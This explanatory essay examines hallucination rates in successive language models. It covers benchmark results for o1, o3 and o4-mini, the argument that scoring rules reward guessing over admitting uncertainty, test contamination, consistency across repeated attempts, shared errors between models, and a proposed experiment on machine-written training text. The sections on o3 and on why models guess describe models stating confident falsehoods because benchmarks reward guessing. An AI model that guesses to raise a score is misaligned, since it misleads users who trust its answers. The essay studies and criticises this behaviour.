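The clearest case of a newer model making more false statements than its predecessor is OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which followed o1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested them and the smaller o4-mini on PersonQA, which asks for publicly known facts about people, and on SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 short factual questions.

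| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The share of false answers about people doubled from o1 to o3. That made o3 worse for anyone who relied on it for such facts, although both tests are designed to provoke errors and don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

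OpenAI's explanation is that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both right and wrong. The PersonQA figures fit this if the models declined every question not counted as right or wrong, which seems likely but isn't stated in the card. In that case, o3 answered 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. Of the 29-point difference, 12 points were right answers and 17 were wrong, so the additional answers were right about 41% of the time, compared with 75% for o1's answers. We'd expect this if o1 mostly declined the questions it was unsure about and o3 guessed.

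A model damaged by bad training data should have lost some right answers, but o3 gave more right answers than o1 on both tests. This makes polluted data an unlikely main cause. It doesn't explain why o3 guessed more, and OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's weaker results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world.

OpenAI's later small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, guessed much less. It declined 52% of SimpleQA questions, against 1% for o4-mini. Its accuracy was only two points lower, and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. OpenAI's two publications give slightly different results for o4-mini, 20% right in one and 24% in the other, so differences of a few points between reports mean little. The later GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, left only about 6% of AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer and got 37% wrong. The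 tests and model sizes differ too much for a strict comparison, but there's no sign of a steady trend towards more or less guessing.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models would state falsehoods even if every page in their training data were correct. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In one example, they asked an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

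Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that wasn't in its training text. Suppose that text contains 100 million correct statements of birthdays, and 20% of them concern a person whose birthday appears only once. A method devised by Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays aren't in the text. A base model learns to write what such a source would write, so it also produces dates for these people, and about 364 times out of 365 the date is wrong.

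The exact result for facts of this kind is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of statements that appear once, *m* the number of possible wrong answers, *N* the number of statements and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text. In the example, *s* is 0.2, *m* is 364 and *N* is 100 million. If δ is close to zero, the error rate is at least about 18%. With only a million statements, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, because the correction for a small sample is larger.

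This applies to base models. A developer can avoid the errors by training a model to say "I don't know", but finished models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It gets 60 right and none wrong if it declines to answer the other 40, but about 64 right and 36 wrong if it guesses. Guessing therefore ranks it higher on any list that counts only right answers, and a developer who chooses between versions by that score will pick the one that guesses.

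Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guessing model scores 28 and the cautious one 60. Under the same rule, o1 scores 31 on PersonQA and o3 scores 26. With a threshold below about 41%, o3 would score higher than o1.

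The mathematics for base models is sound under its assumptions. The account of scoring is an argument about incentives, and the researchers didn't measure the effect by training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. But the argument shows that models can make frequent false statements without a feedback loop between models and the web. Kalai and colleagues add that errors in the training text can push the error rate above their minimum. They also note that post-training removes some of those errors, such as common misconceptions.

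### Leaked and faulty questions

Rising scores show that models are getting more accurate only if the models haven't trained on the questions. The original SimpleQA benchmark has wrong answers in its key and many near-duplicate questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a Google paper, argues that these flaws make it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from better recall or from fitting the test's quirks. Epoch AI suspects that one Chinese model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, trained on questions from the paper's cleaned-up version of the test.

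Some AA-Omniscience questions are public and the rest are private, so if the public ones had leaked into many models, scores on them should be higher. Across 86 models in October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that public scores were on average 0.2 points lower than private ones. That average could hide a leak into a single model, because a ten-point gain for one model would move it by only about 0.1 points. But leaked public questions can't explain a rise in scores across most models.

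### Rare facts and small languages

A model's average score can also rise while it gets worse on rare facts. Suppose 95% of a test's questions are about well-known facts and 5% are about rare ones. If accuracy rises by 4 points on the well-known facts and falls by 20 on the rare ones, the overall score goes up by 2.8 points.

AA-Omniscience consists of hard questions, so recent gains aren't confined to widely covered facts. But its topics, which include law, health and software engineering, were chosen for their economic relevance. A model could improve on all of these and still get worse at obscure facts, such as who built a village church. Testing for this kind of loss would require grouping questions by how often the answer appears in web text from before 2022 and scoring each group separately. Facts that appear only once would matter most, since Kalai and colleagues expect errors to concentrate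 there and a few false pages could outnumber the correct one.

The same problem is worse for small languages. If one in 10,000 test questions were in Greenlandic, losing the language completely would lower the average by at most 0.01 points. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. The closed-book scores above aren't broken down by language, so they can't show whether the machine-translated Wikipedia articles that volunteers have found did any damage.

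### Right once or right every time?

Most tests count how often a model is right on a single attempt, but users also care whether it stays right when they ask again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

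The researchers asked 18 models every question six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, or 16 right answers out of 16. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but passed this stricter test on only 86% of families on average.

If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass about 61% of families, because 0.97^16 is 0.61. The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions that it got right on only some attempts.

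| Model | Right on one attempt | All 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |

The newer version was more consistent in all three pairs. The largest gain, 24 points for Claude Fable, is well beyond the margin of error, and only about two of those points came from fewer refusals. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, had answered wrongly. None of the six models in the table was used to select questions. Comparing a model that was used with a later one would be unfair.

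These results depend more on how well a model reads images than on what it knows. In 73% of the wrong answers, the model had misread an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position. A similar exam on historical or medical facts might show a different trend.

Consistency also depends heavily on the reasoning effort setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35% of families at a low effort and 68% at the highest. A company that lowers the default effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, could undo the gain from a new version on tasks like these, and users would have good reason to think the model had got worse.

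### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model is a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, so their average accuracy is 90% regardless of how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on only 1% of questions, but if they share all their errors, both are wrong on 10% and the second model catches none of the first one's mistakes.

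Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question at least once, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three questions had 11 failures combined. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures fell on a random question. Part of the overlap may occur because some questions are harder than others in the same family.

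Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued more broadly that, on requests with no single right answer, models repeat themselves and resemble each other enough to threaten human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, many models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to fall into just two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this and found that the metaphors didn't form two groups. They also objected to the comparison behind the main result, which measured similarity against answers to unrelated requests. Any two descriptions of a beach will resemble each other more than either resembles a tax form, whoever wrote them. Much of the similarity disappeared with a stricter comparison, but some of it remained, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers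 more varied. The researchers leave open whether the hivemind is real. (Rylan Schaeffer also led *Position*.)

So models probably do resemble each other somewhat more than the request alone would explain, though it's harder to say why. They could have learned from each other's output, but they were also trained on much of the same human-written web text, and developers train them towards similar ideas of a good answer. Similarity at one point in time also doesn't show a trend. Testing for one would require giving the same requests to models from several years, all at the same settings.

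### Finding a hidden cost

Rising accuracy contradicts the simple prediction that later models should know less, but it doesn't show that errors in machine-written text do no harm. Suppose better methods and more computing power would have raised a model's score by 12 points, but training on such errors from the web lowered it by two. The published score would rise by ten, and the two-point loss would be hidden. Successive releases differ in size, data and training all at once, so their scores alone can't separate these effects.

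To isolate the effect of machine-written text on accuracy, a developer would have to train models that differ only in their training text. The simplest test would compare a model trained with the likely machine-written pages from one crawl to a model trained without them. This would show whether those pages affect accuracy, but not why. A third model could help separate the effect of false statements from other effects, such as lost variety.

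| Model | Training text |
|---|---|
| A | A filtered 2026 crawl |
| B | The same crawl, with likely machine-written pages replaced by human pages on the same subjects |
| C | The same crawl as A, with the false claims in machine-written pages corrected |

If C does better than A, the errors themselves do harm. If B does better than C, machine-written text does harm even when it is true.

Deleting the machine-written pages without replacing them would also change which subjects the model learns about. Even with replacements, B would contain the machine text that detectors miss, so the experiment would probably underestimate the harm from machine-written text.

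The researchers would also have to train each model several times, because two runs on the same text can differ by chance. All the models should go through the same post-training. Post-training might remove some errors or teach a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, so the results should list wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Small models would make this affordable, but they may never learn the rare facts that are most at risk, so finding no difference between them would be weak evidence about a large model. To find out whether the loss of accuracy grows with each round of training, the developer would have to publish A's text on something like the open web, let it mix with new pages written by people, and train the next set of models on the mixture.
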